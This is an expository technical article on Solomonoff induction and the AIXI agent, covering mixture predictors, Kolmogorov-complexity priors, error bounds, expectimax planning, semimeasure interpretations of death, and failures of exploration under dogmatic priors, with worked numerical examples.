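# Solomonoff induction as the predictor inside AIXI, and what can replace it in a practical agent

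## Predicting sequences with a weighted average of programs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the weighted average of their predictions. Ray Solomonoff developed the method from 1960 onward. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter made it the predictor inside AIXI, a definition of an agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward in an unknown environment. No program can compute the average exactly, so AIXI cannot be built as defined, and a practical agent needs another predictor. Candidates range from time-limited searches over programs to trained neural networks.

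The theory is simplest for sequences that are unaffected by predictions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) calls such settings passive and gives the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses, which does not affect the weather. This section covers only passive sequences.

### Scoring a forecast

Take a sequence of 0s and 1s. A model ν gives every finite string x a probability ν(x), the probability that the sequence begins with x. For a proper probability measure the empty string has probability 1, and ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1), because every sequence that begins with x goes on with either a 0 or a 1. Forecasts follow by division. The probability that symbol a comes next after x is

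ν(a | x) = ν(xa) / ν(x).

For a fair coin, ν(x) is 2^(−n) for every string of n symbols, and the next symbol is a 1 with probability 1/2 whatever came before. A deterministic rule is also a model, and it assigns probability 1 to a single continuation.

A standard way to score such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit, 1/1000 gives about ten bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, note that large language models train on the same loss.

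The conditional probabilities that ν assigns to the successive symbols of a string x multiply to ν(x), so the log losses add up to −log₂ ν(x), regardless of when the larger losses occurred.

A predictor's total loss means little by itself because some data is harder to predict than other data. No predictor can average less than one bit of loss per flip on fair coin flips, for example. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the total loss of a chosen comparison predictor on the same data. It is negative when the predictor did better than the comparison.

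### Averaging over models

Suppose now that there is a list of candidate models and no knowledge of which one is right. Each model ν gets a prior weight w(ν) above zero, and the weights sum to 1. The mixture ξ is the weighted average

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x),

where the sum runs over all the models on the list. Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights as data arrive. After x, the posterior weight of ν is w(ν)ν(x)/ξ(x), and the mixture's next forecast is the average of the models' next forecasts under these new weights. A model that gave the data a high probability gains weight at the expense of the others. A model that gave the data probability zero drops out for good. At no point does anyone have to select a single best model, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, stress that good prediction does not require identifying the true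 one.

Nearly everything that mathematicians have proved about such mixtures rests on one short observation. None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) ν(x).

This is the dominance inequality. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂ 1/w(ν).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the right side is the total log loss of ν plus a constant. The mixture's regret against any model ν on the list is therefore at most log₂ 1/w(ν). For example, a model with a prior weight of 1/1024 can beat the mixture by at most ten bits, however long the sequence is. The bound holds for every individual string and for all the models on the list at once, with no assumption about where the data came from.

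In a small example, the list holds three models: a fair coin with weight 1/2, "always 1" with weight 1/4, and "alternating 1, 0" with weight 1/4. The data are 1111. The table shows the weights before each symbol, the mixture's probability for a 1, and the loss when the 1 arrives.

| Symbol | Fair coin | Always 1 | Alternating | Probability of a 1 | Loss (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
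| 1st | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 2nd | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.000 | 1.415 |
| 3rd | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/6 | 0.263 | 1.678 |
| 4th | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 9/10 | 0.152 | 1.830 |
| 5th | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0 | 17/18 | | |

The total loss can also be calculated in one step. The mixture gives 1111 the probability 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 9/32, and −log₂ 9/32 is about 1.83 bits. "Always 1" has prior weight 1/4 and no loss on these data, so the mixture's loss is at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Most of the loss comes from the second symbol, which rules out the alternating model. After four symbols the posterior weight of "always 1" is 8/9, and a fifth 1 has probability 17/18, about 0.944. If the 1s continue forever, the total loss approaches 2 bits without reaching it.

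Suppose instead that the fifth symbol is a 0. The mixture gave it probability 1/18, so the loss on this symbol is 4.17 bits and the total loss is exactly 6 bits. The 0 rules out "always 1" and leaves only the fair coin, whose total loss is 5 bits. The regret against the coin is therefore 1 bit, which is log₂ of 1 over its prior weight of 1/2. This is within the limit set by the inequality, even though the mixture had put most of its weight on a wrong model.

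Low regret means that the mixture ξ scores nearly as well as the best model on the list. To conclude that its probabilities are close to the true ones, we must also assume that some model μ on the list generates the data, a condition called the grain of truth. Averaged over the data that μ produces, the regret against μ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ and ξ, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it splits into one term per step. Li and Teng use a known lemma that bounds the sum of squared differences between the two forecasts by ln 2 times this divergence in bits. Since the divergence is at most log₂ 1/w(μ), the expected squared differences, summed over all symbols and time steps, total at most ln 1/w(μ). Because this infinite sum of non-negative terms is finite, the terms must shrink towards zero, so the mixture's forecasts converge to those of μ.

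### All programs as the list of models

We still have to choose which models go on the list and what weights they get. Solomonoff included every model that a computer program can specify, and derived the weights from the lengths of the programs.

Defining this exactly requires a particular kind of computer, called a monotone Turing machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define it as a machine with a one-way, read-only input tape, a one-way, write-only output tape, and a work tape for its calculations. The machine cannot erase an output symbol, so more input can only lengthen the output. A universal monotone machine can simulate every other monotone machine. Its input is a code for some machine T followed by a string p, and its output is whatever T would write on reading p.

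The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a universal machine. A string of one million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical string of a million coin flips has no program much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of a model ν, written K(ν), is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. If the programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, the quantities 2^(−K(ν)) sum to at most 1. They can therefore serve as prior weights, though their exact values depend on the choice of universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter see this prior as a compromise between two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations, because it gives every computable model some weight. It also follows Occam's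 razor, the preference for simple explanations, because each extra bit of description halves a model's weight.

There are two ways to write down the resulting predictor. The version closer to Solomonoff's original idea feeds the universal machine random noise. Fill the input tape with fair coin flips and let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. This equals

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

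where the sum runs over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x. A program is minimal if dropping its last bit would leave too little input to produce x. The forecast for the next symbol is then M(a | x) = M(xa)/M(x), just as for any other model.

Rathmanner and Hutter show that this definition's preference for short programs follows from treating all input strings of some large length L as equally likely, each with probability 2^(−L). A program that needs only k bits runs the same way whatever the remaining L − k bits are, so 2^(L−k) of the strings begin with it, and together they have probability 2^(−k). A program one bit longer begins half as many strings, so it has half the probability.

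M is a semimeasure rather than a probability measure, which means it may lose some of its total probability as a sequence is extended. Some inputs make the machine write x and then run forever without writing anything more. These inputs contribute to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is smaller than M(x). Wood and colleagues prove that this loss never stops. After n symbols the missing share is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), because for every n some programs run another program until it has written n symbols and then halt.

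Solomonoff disliked this leak and preferred to rescale the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they sum to 1. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he had a long technical argument about it with the mathematicians Leonid Levin and Robert Solovay. He also had a practical reason for rescaling, which was the smaller error bound he reports in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, a 2008 restatement of his results. Most later work, including Hutter's, keeps the semimeasure.

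Levin supplied the other way of writing the predictor, as a mixture of the kind in the three-model example:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

The sum runs over all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, which means that its estimates rise towards the true value with no indication of how close they are. It includes semimeasures, even though the processes to be predicted never stall, because no program can list exactly the programs that define proper measures. Levin proved that a program can list the wider class of semimeasures, and the mixture over that class also belongs to it.

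Coin flips on an input tape and a weighted sum over models lead to the same predictor. Wood and colleagues show why by grouping the programs in the sum for M by the machine code they begin with. All programs that start with the code for machine T share a factor of 2^(−length of that code). Taking this factor out of the group's sum leaves the probability that T writes x when its own input is random, which is a semimeasure. Every semimeasure on Levin's list arises from some machine in this way, so M is a weighted sum over the whole list, with weights set by the lengths of the machine codes. Earlier work had shown that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that they define exactly the same set of predictors, except for the value at the empty string.

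The sorting also explains how deterministic machines can represent random processes. A machine can read the first part of its input as code and treat the bits that follow as random draws for that code to use. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, call programs that work this way samplers. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proved that any computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability can replace the fair coin without changing the set of predictors obtained from all compatible universal machines.

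The theory took years to reach its clean form. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff described four models of prediction, one of them based on the lengths of inputs to a universal machine. He acknowledged that only three were certain to be equivalent and that the paper had few rigorous results. Andrei Kolmogorov arrived at the complexity measure independently in 1963–64. In 1970, Levin introduced the framework of semimeasures and proved that M dominates all the others. Solomonoff used this result to prove his main theorem in 1978.

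### How many forecasts can go wrong

The theorem is the squared-error bound from above with the new weights put in. If the prior weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)), then ln 1/w(μ) is K(μ) ln 2. So for data from any computable process μ, the expected squared differences between Solomonoff's forecasts and the true probabilities, summed over all symbols and over an infinite run, satisfy

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + a constant.

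For binary data, many statements of the theorem count only the error in the probability of one symbol, which halves the bound. Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are coin flips. The predictor is not told that the sequence has two parts, but its probabilities tend to 1/2 at the odd places and to certainty about the digit of π at the even places.

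A finite total limits how often a forecast can be badly off. If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, then, ignoring the constant, the expected total squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most 50 ln 2, or about 34.7. Each forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts in an infinite run is below 3,470. For misses of 0.5 or more, the expected number is below 140. These limits hold only on average, and an unlucky run could be much worse, but Hutter and Muchnik (2007) show in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that this is very improbable. They measure the error with the squared Hellinger distance h, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The expected number of steps with h of at least ε is at most (1/ε) ln 1/w(μ), and the chance that the actual number exceeds this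 bound by c/ε or more is at most e^(−c/2).

For a deterministic sequence, the true model has zero log loss, so the predictor's total log loss is at most K(μ) bits, again up to a constant. If one always guesses the more probable of the two symbols, a wrong guess means that the correct symbol had probability at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the log loss. There can therefore be at most about K(μ) wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also concludes that the number of errors is of the order of the complexity of the sequence.

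When the data are random, even a forecaster who knows μ keeps making errors, missing half of all fair coin flips. The mixture's errors should therefore be compared with that forecaster's. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* points out that the 1978 theorem gave no satisfactory bound relative to the informed forecaster, and provides one. Rathmanner and Hutter state a more general result for decisions whose loss lies between 0 and 1 at each step. The square root of the total expected loss under the mixture exceeds the square root of the informed forecaster's total expected loss by at most √(2 ln 1/w(μ)). The extra loss over n steps therefore grows no faster than √n, so the extra loss per step goes to zero.

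The theorem doesn't determine when the errors occur. Solomonoff inferred from it that the error must fall faster than 1/n, but Gács and Vitányi add the condition that the expected error declines smoothly, since a finite sum allows isolated large errors arbitrarily late. A process that changes after a billion steps can still cause a burst of bad forecasts. Solomonoff describes a system that has answered many questions about algebra and suddenly gets questions about linguistics. Its errors jump, but the bound still holds because a process that covers both subjects has a longer description and so a larger K.

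Past data can also reduce the number of future errors. After n symbols x, the bound on future error (measured by the Hellinger distance) is (K(μ | x) + K(n)) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program for μ that may consult x. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with an endlessly repeated image that takes about a million bits to describe. Initially, the bound allows on the order of a million errors. After one complete copy, the program only has to repeat what came before, so the bound falls to a small constant.

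Some of M's individual predictions are strange. After n 1s in a row, M assigns a 0 the probability 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. K(n) is lower when n has a short description, so a 0 is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Both probabilities are negligible, and the bound on total error keeps such peaks small and rare. Hutter and Muchnik describe a related effect with rare symbols. If the true probability of a 1 at step n is 1/(2n³), an endless run of 0s is quite likely, and along that run the ratio of M's probability of a 1 to the true probability grows without limit. The difference between the two probabilities still vanishes, so the theorem holds, but M's probabilities for very rare events can't be relied on to be accurate in relative terms.

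Convergence also holds "with probability 1", which allows exceptions. Hutter and Muchnik showed that, for at least some choices of M, the forecasts fail to converge even on a sequence that would be accepted as typical of μ, in the sense that it passes every computable test of randomness for μ. The exceptional sequences together have probability zero, so this matters more for the theory of randomness than for anyone who needs a predictor.

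The assumption that μ is computable can be relaxed in some cases. If no program can compute a coin's bias, no model on the list matches the coin exactly, but a Bayesian average over all possible biases is itself a simple computable predictor, and M dominates it like any other. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that M does as well as any computable mixture ξ, including continuous ones, to within K(ξ) ln 2 plus a constant. Troiani and Murfet show that, for well-behaved statistical models, the log loss of M exceeds that of the best parameter setting by at most about half the number of parameters times the logarithm of the number of observations. For one unknown bias, this is a total of about five bits after a thousand flips and about ten bits after a million, plus a constant.

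Gács and Vitányi observe that most of the proof uses only the fact that M dominates the models it competes with, and therefore works for any countable family of models, not just programs. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the results to arbitrary classes of models, arbitrary weights and any finite alphabet, and notes that a well-chosen smaller class reduces the computation. The three-model mixture from the table has the same guarantees as Solomonoff's predictor when the data come from one of its three models. But on the sequence 110110110…, both deterministic models fail within three symbols, and the mixture then loses one bit on every symbol, whereas the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor stays below the length of a very short program plus a constant.

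## How AIXI turns predictions into actions

In chess, a player's move changes the position that the player faces next. Hutter designed AIXI for situations like this, in which future observations depend on the agent's actions. Its predictor is Solomonoff's weighted average over programs, except that the programs also receive the agent's actions as input. A planning procedure then uses the predictions to find the action with the highest expected reward.

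### The agent and its environment

In each step k, the agent picks an action aₖ, and the environment responds with a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The actions and percepts so far form the history. In chess, an action is a move and the observation is the opponent's reply. The reward could be 1 for winning a game and 0 at all other times.

The agent aims for a high return, the sum of its future rewards. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses chess to explain why the next reward alone is a poor target. Most moves earn no reward, so an agent that considered only the next one would have no reason to prefer one move to another until the game was almost over. Even with a finer reward, such as a count of the remaining pieces, it would play very badly.

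Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two Turing machines connected by a pair of tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and reads its percepts from the other, and the environment does the reverse. Each machine also has a private work tape. The agent can't read the environment's work tape, so it learns about the environment only through percepts.

An environment model ν gives the probability of each possible percept from the history so far and the action just chosen. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives

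ν(e₁…eₙ ; a₁…aₙ),

the probability that the environment produces the percepts e₁…eₙ if the agent takes the actions a₁…aₙ. Every environment model has to satisfy the chronological condition, which means that an action cannot change the probability of earlier percepts. For every possible last action aₙ,

ν(e₁…eₙ₋₁ ; a₁…aₙ₋₁) = Σ ν(e₁…eₙ ; a₁…aₙ),

where the sum runs over all possible last percepts eₙ. The left side does not contain aₙ, so the right side must come out the same for every choice of aₙ. Without this condition, today's percept could depend on tomorrow's action, and the agent would have no forecast for today until it had decided what to do tomorrow.

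The next percept may depend on the entire history. Many methods in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, assume instead that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Hutter treats the complete history as the state. Because the history grows with every step, no state ever occurs twice.

### Actions as inputs

The semicolon in ν(e₁…eₙ ; a₁…aₙ) separates percepts, which have probabilities, from actions, which do not. Many papers use the vertical bar of conditional probability instead. Aslanides (2016) calls this an abuse of notation in *AIXIJS*, a thesis about a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents. A conditional probability normally comes from a joint distribution, and an environment model contains no joint distribution over actions and percepts. The model works more like a program that takes actions as input and returns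 percepts.

Each new percept changes the models' weights by Bayes' rule, but choosing an action does not change them by itself. If the agent opens a door, it learns about the room behind it from what it then sees, not from having chosen to open the door.

Leaving actions out of the predictions suits a planner, which has to compare the consequences of several actions, including ones it won't take, and which calculates its future choices instead of predicting them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls agents of this type decoupled and studies an alternative in which the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts. Such an agent treats its own actions as evidence, which AIXI does not do. For example, when it plays against an exact copy of itself, it can conclude from its own decision to cooperate that the copy will cooperate too.

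### The AIXI equation

Let m be the last step of the agent's life. In step k, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−length of q).

The symbol in parentheses after each max or Σ is the quantity that varies, and arg max is the action that achieves the maximum. The final sum runs over all programs q that output e₁…eₘ on a universal machine when given a₁…aₘ as input. The equation is easiest to read from the inside out.

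A complete future is one particular choice of actions and percepts from step k to step m. Together with the actual history, it forms a sequence of m actions and m percepts. The program sum is the total weight of the programs that produce exactly these percepts in response to these actions. It excludes programs that contradict the agent's past experience, so the equation needs no separate rule for learning. Dividing the sum by the total weight of all programs that fit the history would turn it into a probability. Hutter omits this division because it would scale the values of all candidate actions by the same factor and not change which action is best.

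As with passive sequences, the deterministic programs also cover processes that involve chance, which Hutter describes as mixtures of deterministic environments. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give an equivalent version of the equation with the mixture

ξ(e₁…eₘ ; a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(e₁…eₘ ; a₁…aₘ)

in place of the program sum. This is Levin's form of Solomonoff's predictor with actions added. The sum runs over all chronological semimeasures that a program can approximate from below.

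The square brackets contain the return of the chosen future. They leave out past rewards, which no action can change. Multiplying the return by the program sum gives more weight to futures that simple programs produce.

The remaining symbols combine the futures. For a given last action aₘ, the innermost Σ(eₘ) adds up the weighted returns over all possible last percepts, which amounts to averaging them. Then max(aₘ) selects the last action with the highest average. The next pair does the same for step m − 1, and so on back to the present. This alternation of averages and maxima, called expectimax, resembles the minimax method for games such as chess, but it averages over percepts instead of assuming the opponent's best reply.

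The maxima over actions and averages over percepts must appear in chronological order in the formula. Each maximum is inside the averages over earlier percepts, so a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. If all the maxima came before all the averages, the agent would have to choose all its actions in advance.

The same calculation is often written as a recursion. Let V(h) be the highest expected return that the agent can achieve after history h. Then

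V(h) = max(a) Σ(e) ξ(e | h a) × [r + V(h a e)],

where ξ(e | h a) is the mixture's probability of percept e after history h and action a, r is the reward in that percept, and V is zero after step m. The term V(h a e) is the value of the situation after an imagined percept, and the forecasts used to calculate it already take that percept into account.

The equation doesn't specify how far ahead the agent should look. Hutter uses a finite lifetime. Another option is discounting, which gives distant rewards less weight so that the sum of infinitely many rewards stays finite. Aslanides measures how far ahead a discounting agent looks by the effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small fraction of the total weight remains. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before it, 99% of the weight falls within the next 459 steps.

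Without a horizon or a discount, an agent may have no best action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment that gives a reward only once, the first time the agent presses a certain button. The reward is 1 − 1/t if this happens at step t. Waiting one more step always raises the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

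### An example with two actions

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B always gives a reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and its mixture assigns a weight of 0.4 to environment 1 and 0.6 to environment 2.

With one step left, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, so the agent takes A. With two steps left, it also has to consider what it will know when it makes its second choice.

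| First action | First reward | Probability | Weight of environment 1 afterwards | Best second action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | A | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | B | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | A | 0.5 |

Taking A first gives a return of 1.0. Taking B first gives 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so the agent now starts with B. It accepts a lower expected reward in the first step because it learns from the result which action to take in the second.

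B is the better choice because the planner updates the weights inside the plan. If it kept them at 0.4 and 0.6 for the second step, it would value B at 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and choose A. An agent that had to fix both actions beforehand would also choose A, since its best plan starting with B is also worth 0.9. So would an agent that planned with only the more probable environment, in which B never gives a reward.

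Testing B is more worthwhile when more steps remain. In expectation, the agent loses at most 0.5 by trying B, and only once, but if it is in environment 1, it gains 0.5 on every remaining step. With n steps left, B is the better first action whenever the weight of environment 1 is above 1/(n + 1). The threshold is 1/3 for two steps and 1% for 99 steps.

Exploration, or trying an action to find out what it does, therefore follows from planning with a mixture, and AIXI has no separate rule or bonus for it. In general, according to Veness and colleagues, the agent gathers information when the expected reduction in uncertainty leads to higher expected reward. Information that cannot improve a later choice has no value to the agent. If A gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.5, the agent would have no reason to test B, because B could never turn out to be better.

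### How accurate the predictions become

The convergence theorem for passive sequences carries over to agents. Let μ be the true environment, and let w(ρ) be the prior weight of a model ρ in the mixture. Veness and colleagues adapt a proof by Hutter to show that for every n and every sequence of n actions,

total expected squared error ≤ min(ρ) [ln 1/w(ρ) + D(μ, ρ)].

The left side sums the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones over all percepts and the first n steps, then averages this sum over the percepts that μ produces. D(μ, ρ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ and ρ over these n steps, with natural logarithms. The minimum is over all models in the mixture.

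As in the passive case, the divergence between μ and ξ bounds the total squared error. This divergence is the expected value of ln μ/ξ, which splits into ln μ/ρ + ln ρ/ξ for any model ρ in the mixture. The expected value of the first part is D(μ, ρ), and by dominance, the second part is at most ln 1/w(ρ). This holds for every ρ in the mixture, so the smallest value of D(μ, ρ) + ln 1/w(ρ) also bounds the error.

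The theorem applies even if the true environment is missing from the mixture, as long as some model in the mixture comes close to it. For example, a crude model with a prior weight of 1/2 and a divergence from the true environment that grows by 0.02 per step gives a bound of 0.69 + 0.02n after n steps. A more accurate model with a weight of 1/1000 and a divergence of 0.001 per step gives 6.91 + 0.001n. The crude model gives the smaller bound for the first 327 steps, and the accurate one does after that.

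If some model's divergence stays below a fixed limit, the total error is finite and the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. If the divergence grows more slowly than n, the average error per step still goes to zero. Veness and colleagues also infer from the theorem that a mixture that keeps predicting badly contains no good model of the environment.

AIXI's mixture includes every computable environment. Choosing ρ = μ makes the divergence zero, and the weight 2^(−K(μ)) turns the bound into

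total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

This is the same limit as for passive prediction. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof. Once they are fixed, the percepts form an ordinary sequence, and the mixture assigns it probabilities as usual. The proof also works if the actions come from a fixed policy, a rule that picks each action from the history.

Hutter extends the convergence to forecasts several steps ahead, which matter more to a planner than forecasts of the next percept alone. Aslanides cites a related result by Jan Leike that the return AIXI expects from its own policy converges, with probability 1, to that policy's expected return in the true environment. Both results concern the actions the agent takes and do not guarantee accurate forecasts for the actions it rejects.

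### Missing probability

Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so its predicted probabilities may add up to less than 1. The recursion for V assigns no reward or later value to the missing probability, so it counts as an outcome with a return of zero.

It also breaks the equivalence between the recursion and the one-line equation. If a program pays a reward of 1 in step k and stalls in the next step, the recursion counts that reward but the one-line equation does not, because the program never outputs the complete sequence e₁…eₘ and so drops out of the sum. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) mentions a proof by Leike and Hutter that the two forms differ for semimeasures, and uses the recursive one.

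Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. A policy picks an action only after a percept, so an agent that receives no percept can never act again. They prove that dying this way has the same value as entering a permanent death state. They construct the death state by assigning the missing probability to a special percept with a reward of 0, which then repeats forever whatever the agent does.

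A return of zero is the worst possible outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Suppose that on its last step an agent can either earn 0.3 or take an action that kills it, which gives a return of 0. It stays alive, because 0.3 is more than 0. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive earns −0.7 while death still gives 0, so the agent kills itself. The same shift would make no difference with proper probability measures, because it would lower the value of every action equally. Martin and colleagues prove this reversal for agents that know their environment and for actions that lead to certain death. They suggest that designers might use it as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also a risk.

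When AIXI has to learn about its environment, survival makes it overconfident that it will keep surviving. For example, it might consider two environments that produce the same percepts with the same relative frequencies, except that one carries a 10% chance of death at every step and the other is safe. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 20 steps, the ratio has fallen to about 12% of its initial value. Only the agent's death could correct the error, and the agent learns nothing after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, the probability of death that AIXI expects along its own sequence of actions goes to zero, whatever the true probability is.

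The estimate can remain high for actions that AIXI avoids. One example is an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never sees anything that would distinguish a deadly cliff from a harmless one, and the weights of the two possibilities do not change.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stalls may just have failed as a predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to non-additive probabilities. In this setting it equals the lowest expected return over all distributions in the set.

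If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the result is the same as with the recursion. Otherwise the two approaches can give different results. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an environment where action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in step t is weighted by 1/2^t. Under the death interpretation, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so always taking action 1 is better. But if 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst continuation after the interaction ends still gives 1 per step. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, raising it to 4/3 and making it the better policy.

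The worst-case approach removes the dependence on the reward range. All the distributions in the set are proper, so subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. Under suitable conditions, a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below, which is not generally possible for the standard value when rewards can be negative. However, Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. As another possible solution, they suggest looking for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities, as Solomonoff did.

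### What a planner needs from its predictor

Even with a computable predictor, the exact expectimax calculation is far too large. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, there are 64 combinations per step and about 280 trillion possible futures over eight steps. Practical planners, such as the Monte Carlo tree search that Veness and colleagues use, examine a sample of these futures instead. A mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, so a planner of this kind can work with a mixture directly. Unless an agent predicts returns directly, a replacement predictor has to do the following:

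- Give a probability for every percept after every candidate action, including actions that the agent has never taken.
- Generate random futures several steps long. The predictor draws a percept from its own probabilities, adds it to the history together with the planner's next action, and continues from there.
- Update its forecasts within each imagined future. In the example with actions A and B, a predictor that ignored the imagined result of B would remove the reason for trying it.
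- Return to the real history after each imagined future. Veness and colleagues reject copying the whole model each time, or rebuilding it from the start, as too slow.
- Learn from each real percept at a low cost that does not grow with the length of the history.

The predictor must be fast because planning requires many predictions for each decision. In a small maze, Veness and colleagues ran 500 simulations per decision and looked ten steps ahead, which requires up to 5,000 imagined percepts for every real one. The simplest mixture stores its models in a list and updates each one after every percept, so the computation per step is proportional to the number of models. Veness and colleagues consider this too slow for the enormous model classes that a general agent needs.

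## Where good prediction does not secure good action

AIXI may never act nearly as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start, even though its predictions approach the true probabilities and its planner picks the best action under those predictions. The convergence theorem covers only the actions that AIXI takes, and the prior can keep AIXI from ever taking better ones. Both problems also occur with much simpler predictors.

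### Beliefs about untried actions

Suppose again that action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B always gives 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. The agent now acts forever, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it. We scale returns so that a reward of 0.5 at every step gives a return of 0.5.

The agent gives environment 1 a weight of 0.05. Always taking A is worth 0.5. If the agent tries B once, it learns which environment it is in. In environment 1, it can continue with B for a return of 1. In environment 2, it gets nothing in this step and then goes back to A, for a return of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying B is therefore worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.4775, so the agent takes A.

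A gives the same reward in both environments, so taking it leaves their weights unchanged. The agent therefore makes the same calculation at every later step and never takes B. If it is in environment 1, it earns half of what it could and remains 95% confident that B gives no reward, even though it has predicted A's reward perfectly from the first step.

A more patient agent explores more readily. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the agent tries B when the weight of environment 1 is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold is about 9% for γ = 0.9 and about 1% for γ = 0.99. It is above zero for every γ below 1, so for each such γ some prior keeps the agent from trying B.

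This mixture has only two models, and one of them is true, so the failure is not caused by the size of AIXI's class or by a missing true model. In richer classes, many models link the actions, so the percepts after A also give evidence about B, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee such links.

### A prior that holds the agent to one policy

In passive prediction, the choice of universal prior has a limited effect, because switching to another universal machine changes K(μ), and with it the error bound, by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no comparable protection against a bad choice of prior. For any computable policy π, the paper constructs a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as the expected return of π stays above some small number ε.

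They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. After the first action that π would not take, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

It is still universal, because it gives every environment in ξ a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call its prior dogmatic.

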